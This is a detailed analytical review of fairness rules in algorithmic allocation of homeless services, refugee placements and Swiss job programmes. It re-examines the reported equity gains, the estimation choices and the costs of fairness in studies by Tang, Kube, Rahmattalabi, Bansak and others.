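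*Proportional fairness* is a compromise between increasing the total benefit and not leaving any group out. It maximises the product of the groups' benefits, adjusted for group size, and this product falls towards zero if any group gets almost no benefit.

### How a fairness rule changes the shadow prices

Under Tang and colleagues' policy, each person joins the queue for the programme whose predicted outcome for them, minus its shadow price, is largest. A fairness constraint adds its own shadow price, which measures how much the total outcome would improve if the agency relaxed the constraint slightly.

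For allocation parity, the person joins the queue for the programme t with the largest value of

m_t(x) − μ_t − γ_t(g) / p_g,

where μ_t is the ordinary price of a place, p_g is the group's share of applicants, and γ_t(g) combines the shadow prices of the fairness constraints that involve group g. The extra term raises the price for a group that would otherwise receive too many places and lowers it for one that would receive too few.

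Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, and a price of 0.20 gives places in a programme to 15% of the men and 5% of the women. Setting γ to 0.02 for men and −0.02 for women raises the price to 0.24 for men and lowers it to 0.16 for women, which might bring both rates to 10%. A man who would gain 22 points then loses his place, and a woman who would gain 18 points gets one.

For outcome parity, the rule rescales the predicted outcomes and leaves the price alone:

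(1 − γ(g) / p_g) × m_t(x) − μ_t.

If women have worse outcomes, the rule might multiply their predicted outcomes by 1.2 and men's by 0.8. Suppose a person needs a gain of more than 0.22 to get a place. A woman whose chance of a good outcome would rise from 30% to 50% gains only 0.20, but rescaling raises this to 0.24, so she gets a place. A man with a gain of 0.25 loses the place he would otherwise have got, because his gain now counts as 0.20. The agency is in effect giving women's gains more weight, as in a welfare function.

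With a single programme, allocation parity and outcome parity both set a different cut-off for each group. With several, allocation parity can make one programme harder for a group to get and another easier, while outcome parity applies the same multiplier to every programme for that group.

Tang and colleagues include a tolerance in their constraints because an agency may accept a small gap between groups. They also describe one-sided constraints, which require minority groups to do at least as well as the majority. If no allocation can bring the gap within the tolerance, the optimisation has no solution.

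Both rules depend on each applicant's group, so two people who differ only in race can get different decisions, which may be unlawful. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* describes a way to achieve allocation parity without a separate cutoff for each group. The analyst adjusts the characteristics that a policy uses until they are statistically independent of group membership, then learns the policy from the adjusted versions. The adjustment still requires data on people's groups.

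### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the amount by which a fairness rule worsens the total outcome. Bachmat and Livni Navon define it in two ways, as

best total without the rule ÷ best total with the rule,

or as the difference between the two totals. In the example of Ruth and Martin, splitting the places equally between their groups reduced the expected number housed from 100 to 87.5, a price of 12.5 people or a ratio of 1.14.

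The ratio can be far higher. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 100 people would keep a home only if they got a place in a programme, and nobody else would benefit. The agency has 20 places. Its records identify exactly who would benefit in the first group but give no information about who would benefit in the second. The most efficient policy gives every place to the first group and helps 20 people.

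*Equal opportunity*, a rule from research on fair prediction, requires that the same share of the people who would benefit get a place in each group. In the poorly documented group, only one place in ten goes to someone who would benefit, so that group needs ten times as many places. It gets about 18 of the 20, and the programme helps fewer than four people in total, for a ratio of 5.5. Max-min fairness gives the same result here, while allocation parity gives each group 10 places and helps 11 people, for a ratio of 1.8.

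Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price of equal opportunity and of max-min fairness has no upper limit when places are scarce and one group's records are poor. Their theory concerns places allocated by predicted risk, but the same arithmetic applies to gains. The price of proportional fairness has an upper limit. In this example, that rule also splits the places equally, and the ratio could never exceed 2, however rare the people who benefit became. Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a milder form of equal opportunity, which counts only the people an agency could reach if it gave a group every place. That number is 20 in the well-documented group and 2 in the other, so the milder rule again gives each group 10 places.

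A fairness rule has a shadow price of zero if the most efficient policy already satisfies it, because the rule then changes nothing. This happened with the outcome constraint that Tang and colleagues tested in Los Angeles, which required non-White groups to do at least as well as White people. Both the historical placements and the unconstrained policy already met it, so the near-zero shadow price cannot show how much efficiency would be lost by closing a gap that did exist.

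The rule can also make the allocation fairer with little loss of total benefit because it only exchanges people close to the cut-off. Replacing a man who would gain 22 points with a woman who would gain 18 loses 4 points, so 100 such exchanges mean four fewer people housed. The loss per exchange may grow if the agency wants to close a larger gap, because it then has to exchange people whose gains are further apart.

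Finally, a small percentage fall in the total can be a large fall in what a programme achieves. For Ruth's and Martin's groups, the equal split reduced the total number housed by 12.5%, but it reduced the number housed because of the programme by 42%, from 30 to 17.5.

### The fairest policy among the efficient ones

A policy that gives nobody anything satisfies allocation parity and gain parity exactly. Agencies would not choose it, but it shows that a fairness constraint can be met by making people worse off. *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) proposes an alternative based on the medical principle "first do no harm". The agency considers only *Pareto optimal* policies, meaning that no other available policy would make one group better off without making another worse off. It then chooses the fairest of these.

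For two groups, let W₁(π) and W₀(π) be their average gains under a policy π. Viviano and Bradic find the Pareto optimal policies by maximising

α W₁(π) + (1 − α) W₀(π)

for different values of α between 0 and 1. An ordinary efficient policy sets α to the first group's share of the population, so a small minority counts for little. Here the agency does not have to choose α and defend it. It chooses a measure of unfairness, such as the difference in rates of access or in average gains, and the method finds the α that makes it smallest.

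Another measure they consider is whether people would benefit from misreporting their group. Separate shadow prices for men and women create this incentive, because a man facing a shadow price of 0.24 would do better if the agency recorded him as a woman.

Viviano and Bradic tested the method on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for students in North America, 26% of them women. Success meant that a student was working in the start-up after the programme ended. A policy could select at most 150 applicants. The most efficient policy gave estimated success rates of 37.6% for women and 27.2% for men. They also considered policies that could not use gender and had to benefit women at least as much as men. The best of these gave estimated rates of 33.1% for women and 26.5% for men, so rules intended to protect women left both groups worse off.

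When the aim was to make selection rates as equal as possible, the fairest Pareto optimal policy selected 43.3% of women and 20.8% of men. It improved women's results considerably, but the overall success rate fell from about 30% to about 27%. All these estimates are rough because there were so few applicants. The method always chooses the fairest of the Pareto optimal policies, even when it is only slightly fairer than another and greatly lowers overall success. An agency that wants to limit that loss has to add the limit itself.

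## What equity gains have the studies of homeless services reported?

The equity claims for these methods in homeless services come mainly from four studies published in 2022 and 2023. Two use the same St. Louis records. Kube and colleagues used an optimiser to reassign households to services week by week. Kube, Das and Fowler, in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, then turned similar predictions into simple rules about whom to serve first. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) designed eligibility rules for homeless young people in 16 American communities, and Tang and colleagues tested their shadow-price queues on records from Los Angeles. All the gains are estimates of what would have happened under a different allocation, and none of the studies changed anyone's housing.

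| Study | People | Good outcome | Actual practice | Proposed policy | Reported results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, weekly optimiser | 10,043 households, 2009–2012 | No request for help within two years | 71.6% | 74.0% | People homeless at entry gain, larger families lose |
| St. Louis, priority rules | The same 10,043 households | The same | 72.2% | 73.2% | Smaller disadvantage for women and for young people on their own |
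| 16 communities, eligibility rules | About 6,150 young people, 2015–2017 | Stable exit from homelessness | 73% | 75% | Black people and under-17s gain |
| Los Angeles, shadow prices | 63,764 people, 2015–2019 | No new shelter or outreach enrolment within two years | 59.5% | 62.5% | Black, Hispanic and White people gain |

The estimated gains over actual practice range from one to about three percentage points. Some of the papers' headline percentages are much larger because they are based on a weaker comparison or express the gain relative to the starting rate.

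### Data and outcomes

The two St. Louis studies use different definitions of who could have received homelessness prevention, and the difference matters a great deal in judging who gained. For the weekly optimiser, Kube and colleagues treated three quarters of the households in their full dataset as eligible, including people who were staying with relatives or leaving hospital or jail. For the priority rules, they counted only households that did not meet the federal definition of homelessness, which were 49% of the 10,043.

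The youth study started with 10,922 people. Rahmattalabi and colleagues left out 4,713 of them (43%) because their outcomes were pending or unknown, and a few dozen more for other reasons. They designed the policy on the earlier half of the remaining records and tested it on the later half. If the people with unknown outcomes fared differently from the rest and made up a larger share of some racial groups than of others, the results by race could be wrong in either direction.

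A young person counted as a success if they moved from homelessness to their family, a home they had found themselves, rapid rehousing or supportive housing, and then stayed housed or found another home within 30 days. Death and imprisonment counted as failures, whereas in the Los Angeles data they could be mistaken for successes.

The youth definition also counts a housing placement as an exit from homelessness. A young person placed in supportive housing succeeds by staying there, while one who receives only services has to find somewhere to live. Giving a group more placements will therefore tend to raise its measured success rate.

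### How large are the overall gains?

The model predicted 2,855 returns to homeless services with the services that St. Louis households actually received, and 2,611 with the optimised placements, a reduction of 244, or 8.5%. Kube and colleagues reported a reduction of 5.57% because they compared the 2,611 predicted returns with the 2,765 actual ones. The model had overestimated returns under actual practice by 90 and may well have done the same for the new placements, so 8.5%, which compares two predictions, is the better summary of the model's results. But an error of 90 in a simple total is more than a third of the predicted reduction of 244.

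Reassigning households among the existing services could not have achieved much more. Kube and colleagues estimate that if all 13,940 households in the full dataset had received the service that was best for them, with no limit on places, the return rate would have been 25.0% instead of the actual 28.6%.

The priority rules lowered predicted returns from 27.8% to 26.8% without raising costs. An optimiser with the same budget lowered them to 26.2%, so the simple rules achieved a little over 60% of the optimiser's improvement. With a budget 25% larger, the optimiser lowered them to 25.6%.

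The number of households these percentages represent is unclear. Kube and colleagues equate the 2.2-point improvement under the larger budget with 113 households, which would be right if the percentages covered only the 5,101 households that were ineligible for prevention. But the return rates appear to describe all 10,043 households, 27.5% of whom actually returned, so the improvement would be about 220 households. The priority rules would then have prevented roughly 100 returns among households that entered over three years, or about 50 if the percentages cover only the 5,101.

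In Los Angeles, the published gain grew from 1.9% in the first version of the paper to 5.16% in the revised one, partly because the units changed. The 1.9% was a difference in percentage points, from 60.35% under the historical placements to 62.25% under the new policy. The 5.16% is a relative increase, from 59.46% to 62.53%, or 3.07 percentage points. The first version's gain was 3.1% in relative terms.

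The rest of the increase probably comes from new estimates of how people would have fared in programmes they did not receive. Tang and colleagues chose among several models to make these estimates, and for the revised version they also considered propensity-weighted and doubly robust methods. The estimated success rate of the historical placements fell, and that of the new policy rose. If the choice of model was the reason, it changed the estimated gain by more than one percentage point, which is a lot for a gain of three points.

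The revised results also contain an arithmetic error. Tang and colleagues estimate that strictly applying the VI-SPDAT cut-offs would have given a success rate of 59.80%, which they list as 0.01% better than the historical placements. The correct figure is 0.57%. The conclusion that the cut-offs and actual practice performed about equally well still holds.

In the youth study, by contrast, Rahmattalabi and colleagues estimate that strict use of the cut-offs would have given only 63% of young people a stable exit, while 73% achieved one in practice. Even serving everyone in order of arrival would have done better, at 66%. One reason is that the estimated effect of rapid rehousing was largest for people who scored above 7, whom the cut-offs exclude from that programme.

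This explains the study's most impressive number, a 19% improvement in stable exits, which is a relative increase from the 63% expected under strict use of the cut-offs to 75%. The improvement over what communities actually did was two percentage points. The test half of the data included about 3,000 young people, so even a simple success rate would have a margin of error of around 1.6 points, and the estimate for a policy that nobody has used is less certain.

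The Los Angeles gain implies that the housing programmes would achieve much more, though it is small as a share of everyone assessed. Tang and colleagues estimate that 54.25% of people would have had a good outcome if nobody had received housing. The historical placements therefore added about 5.2 percentage points, and the new policy would have added about 8.3, nearly 60% more, with the same number of places. If there were places for 22.9% of people, as in the years used to build the policy, a place would raise a person's chance of a good outcome by an average of about 36 percentage points, up from about 23.

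Those are very large effects. Most of the places were in rapid rehousing, and Blackwell and Gross's upper limit for the effect of securing a home through it was 20 points. They measured a different outcome over a different follow-up period, and supportive housing may well have a larger effect. Still, the comparison suggests that the Los Angeles model may overestimate what reallocation can achieve.

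Two of the studies also report shorter waits. In the youth study, the average fell from 157 days in practice to 143. Tang and colleagues simulated average waits of 18 days for rapid rehousing and 30 for supportive housing, against historical averages of between 213 and 373 days. This comparison is biased in favor of the new policy, because many people it would turn down never join a queue and the simulation leaves out delays from lost identity documents and missed phone calls.

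### Did people in greater need gain?

The optimised placements in St. Louis lowered the predicted risk of return for 3,522 households (35%) and raised it for 2,133 (21%). The remaining 4,388 kept the service they already had. Households in worse circumstances were more likely to gain:

| Household | Predicted risk falls | Predicted risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless at entry | 80% | 10% |
| At imminent risk of losing their home | 5% | 36% |
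| Came from a home they owned, without a subsidy | 3% | 43% |
| Head of household has a disabling condition | 41% | 19% |
| Head of household has no disabling condition | 34% | 21% |

The households that gained had called the homelessness hotline 3.7 times on average before they entered the system, compared with 1.4 times for those that lost. Their monthly income was also lower, at $872 compared with $2,009. Kube and colleagues call this pattern perhaps their most striking discovery.

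Part of the reported gain may not be real, because of how the study handled prevention. Only 14% of households that received prevention returned within two years, compared with 43% of those that went to a shelter. Much of this difference probably arises because people who receive prevention usually still have a home. The model adjusted for housing status at entry, but its estimates of how homeless people would fare with prevention were guesses, since the service was designed for people who were not yet homeless. When the optimiser moved a household from a shelter to prevention, the predicted risk of return fell by 12 percentage points on average, the largest improvement from any kind of move.

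The optimiser made room in prevention programmes by moving other households to shelters. Some of the apparent benefit to people in greater need may therefore come from giving people who were already homeless help meant for keeping a home, while households that had homes lost that help.

Kube and colleagues used a stricter definition of eligibility in the second St. Louis study to address this problem. Without it, they explain, comparing prevention with other services could confuse the effect of the service with the effect of having a home. Every household that met the stricter definition was predicted to do best with prevention, which lowered the risk of return by 7.8 points compared with a shelter.

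In the other two studies, too, the people in greatest need appeared to benefit most. Rahmattalabi and colleagues estimate that the effects of both rapid rehousing and supportive housing rise with a young person's vulnerability score. Tang and colleagues checked whether their policy would neglect vulnerable people who respond poorly to housing, and found that the most vulnerable people tended to gain most and so received priority. The policy departed from the historical placements usually because of information outside the VI-SPDAT, such as whether someone had a job.

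These results suggest that maximising total benefit need not mean abandoning the worst off, but they are based on the same estimated effects that the policies rely on. If caseworkers had chosen the most promising candidates for housing among highly vulnerable people, the estimates would overstate how much housing helps that group.

### Families, women and young people on their own

Larger families most clearly lost out under the weekly optimiser. Households whose predicted risk rose had 1.4 children on average, compared with 0.5 among those whose risk fell. The optimiser also lowered predicted risk for a smaller share of households headed by a woman (31%) than of those headed by a man (43%), though it raised it for similar shares (22% and 20%).

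Kube and colleagues designed the priority rules with community partners who were concerned about such groups. The rules give prevention to every eligible household. Among households not eligible for prevention, those that report at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and a disability) get priority for transitional housing, which offers up to two years of shared accommodation with support. Families with children that report fewer than two of these problems get priority for rapid rehousing. Everyone else enters a lottery for the remaining places.

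Across all households ineligible for prevention, transitional housing lowered the estimated risk of return by 2 percentage points more than rapid rehousing did, but this estimate was uncertain, with a 95% range from 12 points better to 7 points worse. The estimated differences were larger within specific groups. Households with combined problems were 6.1 points less likely to return after transitional housing than after rapid rehousing, while families without such problems were 3.2 points less likely to return after rapid rehousing.

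The community partners had expected households with mental health problems to do well in transitional housing. When the estimates suggested the opposite, Kube and colleagues removed mental health from the definition of combined problems. They then used predictions from the same model to judge how well the rules worked. A fairer test would have used new households, because rules adjusted to fit a set of estimates will look good when judged by the same estimates.

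Kube and colleagues compared groups by taking the gains and shortfalls described in the previous section and subtracting what each group would have had under a random allocation. They present the results as two measures of equity. But a household's gain and shortfall add up to the same amount under any allocation, so after the subtraction the two measures are equal in size and opposite in sign. Agreement between them is therefore not additional evidence.

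Actual practice had favoured families, and they received about the same gain under the priority rules. The optimiser with the same budget put them at a disadvantage. Households headed by women did worse than those headed by men under every allocation, but the gap was much smaller under the priority rules than under actual practice or the optimiser. Both the rules and the optimiser reduced the disadvantage of unaccompanied young people aged 18 to 24.

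None of the allocations especially favoured Black households, which made up about four fifths of the total. Yet the preprint's abstract claims that the rules "disproportionately benefited marginalized and minoritized populations". *Community- and data-driven homelessness prevention and service delivery* (2023), the version published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, claims that the rules reduce disparities for women and unaccompanied young people "without excluding" Black households or families with children. This narrower claim fits the results better. The study is evidence of a possible gain for women and unaccompanied young people, but not of a gain in racial equity.

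### Race and age

The study of the weekly optimiser provides no evidence about race either. Kube and colleagues included race among their model's inputs but left it out of their breakdown of who gains and who loses.

The strongest claim of a racial gain comes from the youth study. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that the rate of exit from homelessness would be 7% higher for Black people and 15% higher for people under 17. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, and the abstract does not name the policy used for comparison, although actual practice is the natural candidate. The longer version of the paper, *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, gives the success rate of whichever group was worst off under each policy:

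| Policy | Worst-off racial group | Worst-off age group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 69% | 64% |
| Fair policy, with eligibility that depends on race or age | 76% | 74% |
| Fair policy, with the same eligibility for every group | 73% | 69% |

These figures fit either reading. If Black people were the worst-off racial group in practice, their rate could have risen by 7 percentage points, from 69% to 76%. If the worst-off group was instead the mixed category labelled "Other", the rate for Black people could have risen from 71% to 76%, a relative increase of 7%.

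For under-17s, a rise from 64% to 74% would be a relative increase of about 16%, close to the published 15%. However, the 74% may be the rate for older youth, in which case under-17s could have reached 79%, an increase of 15 points. It is therefore unclear whether the published 15% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. In either case, the lowest rate among the racial groups rose by 7 points, and the lower of the two age-group rates rose by 10 points.

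A large part of these gains depends on treating people differently by race or age. The policy designed to be fair across racial groups made Black youth with mid-range vulnerability scores eligible for supportive housing, while others needed a higher score. The policy designed to be fair across age groups made people under 17 eligible whatever their score. When the eligibility rules were the same for every group, the worst-off racial group gained 4 points instead of 7, and the worst-off age group gained 5 instead of 10. Rahmattalabi and colleagues defend the use of race as a form of affirmative action. Their community advisers, who included people who had experienced homelessness, had called for special provision for historically disadvantaged groups.

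The youth study also shows that equal access can conflict with equal outcomes. Serving everyone in order of arrival gave all groups the same chance of getting into each programme, but Black youth had the worst outcomes under that policy.

In Los Angeles, optimising for the total did not improve racial equity in access to supportive housing. Tang and colleagues found that their policy without fairness constraints slightly reduced Black people's access relative to White people's, compared with historical placements. Hispanic people and those in the "Other" category had been less likely than White people to receive supportive housing, and the policy left similar gaps. Access to rapid rehousing became more even across groups. In the first version of the paper, Tang and colleagues had judged the policy less fair than historical practice for both kinds of housing, so this result also changed with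 the revision.

Outcomes improved for Black, Hispanic and White people. Tang and colleagues do not list the "Other" category among the groups that gained. Their predictions were also least reliable for this group, probably because it was small.

The racial gap that LAHSA found in returns to homelessness after supportive housing does not appear in the Los Angeles study's main outcome. In the test data, Black people and the other minority groups already did at least as well as White people under the historical placements. Both findings can be true, because LAHSA looked at people in supportive housing, while Tang and colleagues averaged over everyone assessed, most of whom received no housing. An improvement in the study's measure would therefore not show whether the gap in supportive housing had narrowed.

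### What did the fairness rules cost?

The constraint on outcomes barely lowered the success rate, but this is weak evidence that fairness requires little sacrifice, because the historical placements in Los Angeles already satisfied that constraint. The constraint on access is a better test, because the unconstrained policy did not satisfy it. Requiring that minority groups be at least as likely as White people to receive each type of housing lowered the overall success rate from 62.53% to 62.51%. Tang and colleagues equate the full gain of 3.07 points with roughly 500 more people leaving homelessness each year, so this drop would mean about three fewer. The drop may be so small because the gap for Black people was slight and few housing places had to be reassigned. It could be larger in a city with wider gaps.

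In the youth study, the policy designed to be fair by race achieved a success rate of 76%, compared with 75% for the policy without a fairness constraint. Adding a constraint to an otherwise identical problem cannot improve the best solution. The fair policy did better either because it could set different eligibility rules for each race, which the unconstrained policy could not do, or because of noise in the estimates. To measure how much the fairness constraint lowers the success rate, Rahmattalabi and colleagues would have had to let both policies use race.

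The St. Louis optimiser allows a cleaner comparison, though its constraint protected individual households rather than racial groups. When Kube and colleagues barred any household's predicted risk from rising by more than five percentage points, predicted returns rose from 2,611 to 2,644, so the capped policy still avoided 211 of the 244 returns that the uncapped policy avoided. The number of households made worse off fell from 2,133 to 1,678, and most of their losses were very small. The number made better off also fell, from 3,522 to 2,619, because many more households were not reassigned. A cap of one point still left a modest overall improvement.

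## What has been found for refugees and jobseekers?

Every estimate for homeless services assumes that the records contain whatever caseworkers considered when they placed people. This assumption is more plausible for refugees, because the officials who decide where they live often know little beyond the file. In the United States, nine non-governmental agencies resettle refugees. Placement officers choose a location before a refugee arrives, without an interview, and mainly according to which local offices have room. Switzerland assigns asylum seekers to its 26 cantons at random, in proportion to each canton's population.

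Exchangeability then follows largely from the procedure. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, found that actual American placements led to only slightly higher predicted employment than random ones would have, so officers do not seem to have steered people towards places where they would do well. Refugees with family in the country are an exception because they usually join their relatives, so researchers leave these refugees out when they simulate a reallocation.

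The scarcity is also different. Everyone gets a location, but each location can take only a limited number of people. If one town raised everybody's chance of a job by 10 percentage points, total employment would be the same whoever went there. An algorithm can raise the total only if some people benefit more than others from a particular place. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

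### How much could better matching raise employment?

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), introduced the approach, which researchers now call outcome-based matching. They fitted a separate model for each location to predict a refugee's chance of finding work there from characteristics such as country of origin, language, age and gender. They then calculated the probability that at least one member of each family would find work, since families move together. If two adults have chances of 30% and 40%, that probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%, assuming their chances are independent. Finally, an optimiser assigned families to locations to maximise the average probability, while sending each location as many families as it had actually received.

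The American data covered 33,782 refugees of working age who arrived between 2011 and 2016. Bansak and colleagues trained the models on earlier arrivals and reassigned 919 people from the third quarter of 2016. Under the actual placements, 34% were employed 90 days after arrival, compared with a predicted 48% under the new ones. For Switzerland, they reassigned 888 people who had arrived in 2013, and employment in the third year rose from 15% to a predicted 26%. The gains of 14 and 11 percentage points are several times larger than the one to three points estimated for homeless services, though the outcomes are very different.

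Bansak and colleagues add that chances of employment rose across the whole distribution, including among the people least likely to find work. But this compares the two sets of predictions as wholes, not person by person, so the lowest tenth of chances can be higher under the new placements even if some people are placed somewhere worse for them. The main results are also broken down by location and not by nationality, gender or education, so they are not evidence about equity between groups.

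The predicted gains may be too large, because the same models were used to choose the placements and to evaluate them. Suppose a refugee's true chance of finding work is 40% in each of 35 locations, and the predictions have random errors of about 5 points. The highest of the 35 predictions will be around 50%, so sending the refugee there will seem to add 10 points when it adds nothing. This is known as the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) tests for it in a simulation modelled on the American data, in which no assignment could change the expected employment rate. All the model-based evaluations still showed an improvement, even though the prediction models were accurate and the past assignments were random.

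Random assignment lets analysts check the gains without relying on the predictions. Some refugees happened to go to the location the algorithm would have chosen, and analysts can count how many of them found work, using propensity weights. With dozens of locations there are few such people, so the result is imprecise. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues applied this method and several doubly robust ones to American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). The estimated gains were consistent with those published in 2018 and statistically significant in most cases. The winner's curse is therefore unlikely to explain the whole American gain.

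### Placing people as they arrive

The 2018 method places a large group of people all at once, but agencies have to place each family before they know who will come later. A "greedy" approach, which sends each family to the best location still open, uses up the most valuable places too early. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that avoids this by giving each location a shadow price, an estimate of how much a place there is worth to later arrivals. The system achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of future arrivals, compared with under 90% for greedy approaches. A leading American resettlement agency uses it as part of its placement software.

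When a family arrives, Bansak and Paulson's algorithm instead draws ten possible sequences of later arrivals from the previous year's records and finds the best overall assignment for each sequence. It then sends the family to the location it gets most often in the ten solutions. On 1,175 cases from 2016, this achieved 95% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge, compared with 81% for greedy placements, 69% for the actual placements and 67% for random ones. All these figures are based on predicted employment, which Bansak and Paulson treat as correct.

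Similar families often arrive together, for instance after a crisis in one country, and the algorithm tends to send them all to the same place. In the simulation, the average location had no cases 18% of the time and an average backlog of more than 15 cases the rest of the time. Bansak and Paulson therefore designed a second version that also steers families away from locations with a backlog. In one configuration, it cut waiting by 88% and idle time by 76%, while employment fell by only 2%.

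### Fairness between groups of refugees

An algorithm that maximises total employment can consistently send one group to the worse locations. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of finding work in the first location and 70% in the second. For group B, the chances are 20% and 10%. The most efficient assignment sends all of group A to the first location and all of group B to the second, and 50 people find work in total. Group B's members would be twice as likely to find work in the first location.

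Freund and colleagues let policymakers set a minimum average employment rate for each group, and consider three ways of choosing it. Applied to the example, they give these results:

| Rule | Minimum for each group | Group A | Group B | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | None | 90% | 10% | 50 |
| Random | The rate it would have under random placement | 80% | 15% | 47.5 |
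| Proportional | The best rate it could reach with a proportional share of every location's places | 80% | 15% | 47.5 |
| Max-min | The highest rate that every group can reach | 70% | 20% | 45 |

The random and proportional rules give the same result here only because the members of each group are identical. If they differed, a group could use its share of places better than random placement would, so the proportional rule would set a higher minimum. All three rules measure equity by outcomes, but none requires the groups' outcomes to be equal.

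To meet the minimums, the algorithm scales up the predicted chances of groups that would otherwise fall short, then subtracts each location's shadow price, much as Tang and colleagues' rule for outcome parity does. If it doubles group B's predicted chances, moving a member of group B to the better location counts as a gain of 20 points instead of 10, the same as moving a member of group A.

Freund and colleagues tested the method on data from the United States and the Netherlands, with groups defined by country of origin, age or education. Ordinary shadow-price assignment, assignment with perfect knowledge of arrivals, and random placement all often left groups below their minimum. Scaling the predictions lowered total employment by at most about 1%, but it could still leave small groups, such as refugees from a country with few arrivals, below their minimum.

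A second version of the algorithm holds some places in reserve and occasionally sends someone from a group that is falling behind to their best location. It came close to every group's minimum in every test, and lowered total employment by up to about another 1%. The overall loss given in the paper's abstract is higher, at roughly 1% to 5%.

These results assume that the predictions of employment are completely accurate. In practice, predictions for small groups will usually be less accurate, and the winner's curse may then inflate those groups' expected employment the most. A small group could therefore appear to meet its minimum when it does not.

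### Has a field trial reported results?

All the gains described so far are estimates for people officials had already placed by other means. Switzerland launched a prospective test in 2018. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group that developed the algorithm, described a design with 2,000 people, half placed with the algorithm and half at random. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), last updated in March 2024, still described the method as in testing. It quoted the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, as saying that ETH Zurich, the university involved, predicted a significant increase in employment.

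*Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), a review of 181 publications, reports that outcome-based matching improved employment within existing quotas in a randomised trial. The review's abstract does not give the size of the improvement or any results by group. It also does not name the country, so the trial may or may not be the Swiss pilot. Hainmueller helped to develop the method, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a prediction. The reported improvement is in average employment, which can rise while one group loses, as group B does in Freund and colleagues' example.

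### Job programmes and unequal prospects

Job programmes are closer to homeless services, because caseworkers choose who takes part. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026) uses the records of 62,475 people in German-speaking Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003. Caseworkers assigned people to programmes based on their own view of each person's prospects, and jobseekers could not refuse. The estimates therefore depend on exchangeability, but the records cover much of what a caseworker might have considered, including the jobseeker's past earnings, qualifications and employability, and the caseworker's own age, education and experience.

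Körtner and Bach used doubly robust scores to estimate how many months of employment each programme added:

| Programme | Participants | Average effect | Effect for the quarter with the worst prospects | Effect for the quarter with the best prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | 858 | 3.3 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| Computer skills | 905 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Language skills | 1,504 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
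| Job search assistance | 11,610 | −1.0 | 0.7 | −2.2 |

Except for language courses, the programmes helped people with poor prospects (low predicted employment without a programme) more than people with good ones, so an efficient allocation already favours people with poor prospects. When Körtner and Bach reassigned everyone to maximise total employment, using no more places than before, jobseekers gained an average of 0.90 months of employment compared with no programme. The quarter with the worst prospects gained 1.91 months, and the quarter with the best gained 0.17.

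The average of 0.90 months is probably too high. Across all 62,475 people it comes to about 56,000 months, all of which would have to come from 14,877 programme places. Each place would have to add at least 3.8 months on average, more than the average effect of any of the four programmes, even though 78% of the places are in job search assistance. Careful selection could explain part of the difference. But Körtner and Bach used the same predictions to choose the placements and to evaluate them, so the winner's curse probably contributes as well. Their 95% confidence interval, 0.89 to 0.92, does not account for uncertainty in the prediction models.

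Their main proposal is to give more weight to people with poor outcomes. Instead of the total of the predicted outcomes μ, the agency maximises the sum of

μ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε),

or of log μ when ε is 1. At an ε of 0, this is the ordinary total. At an ε of 1, an extra month of work counts twice as much for someone expected to work 10 months as for someone expected to work 20. Moving from 0 to 1 changed about 6% of the assignments. The gain for the quarter with the worst prospects rose from 1.91 to 2.48 months, while the average gain fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.85.

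The loss was small because the programmes mostly helped people with poor prospects. In simulations with an invented programme, the same change in ε reduced the average gain by 2% when people with poor prospects tended to benefit most, 11% when benefits were unrelated to prospects, and 23% when people with good prospects tended to benefit most.

Körtner and Bach also measured gains by group. Foreign citizens whose native language was not German, French or Italian gained 1.09 months when ε was 0 and 1.47 when it was 1. The gain for everyone else fell from 0.84 months to 0.64. Women's gain hardly changed (from 1.04 months to 1.03), while men's fell from 0.80 months to 0.71 months.

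Whether the change is fairer to the two citizenship groups depends on the measure. It narrows the gap in outcomes, because foreign citizens had worse prospects to begin with and gain more, but it makes the allocation less fair by gain parity. Körtner and Bach build on 2021 work on refugee matching in Sweden by Bansak and Martén, who suggested that an agency might allow one group's gain to be at most a fifth smaller than another's. The gain of the Swiss and other non-disadvantaged jobseekers was already 23% smaller than that of foreign citizens at an ε of 0, and 56% smaller at an ε of 1.

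### Fair predictions and the gender gap

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) shows how a fairness rule can widen a gap between women and men. It simulates a policy for Swiss jobseekers that gives priority to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment and then assigns each of them to a suitable programme. Women have higher predicted risks on average, so they get more of the places. Equal opportunity here means that women and men who become long-term unemployed are equally likely to be flagged as high-risk. Requiring it made women's scores more like men's, which understated women's risk.

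| Size of programmes | Fairness rule for predictions | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Existing | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times larger | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times larger | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

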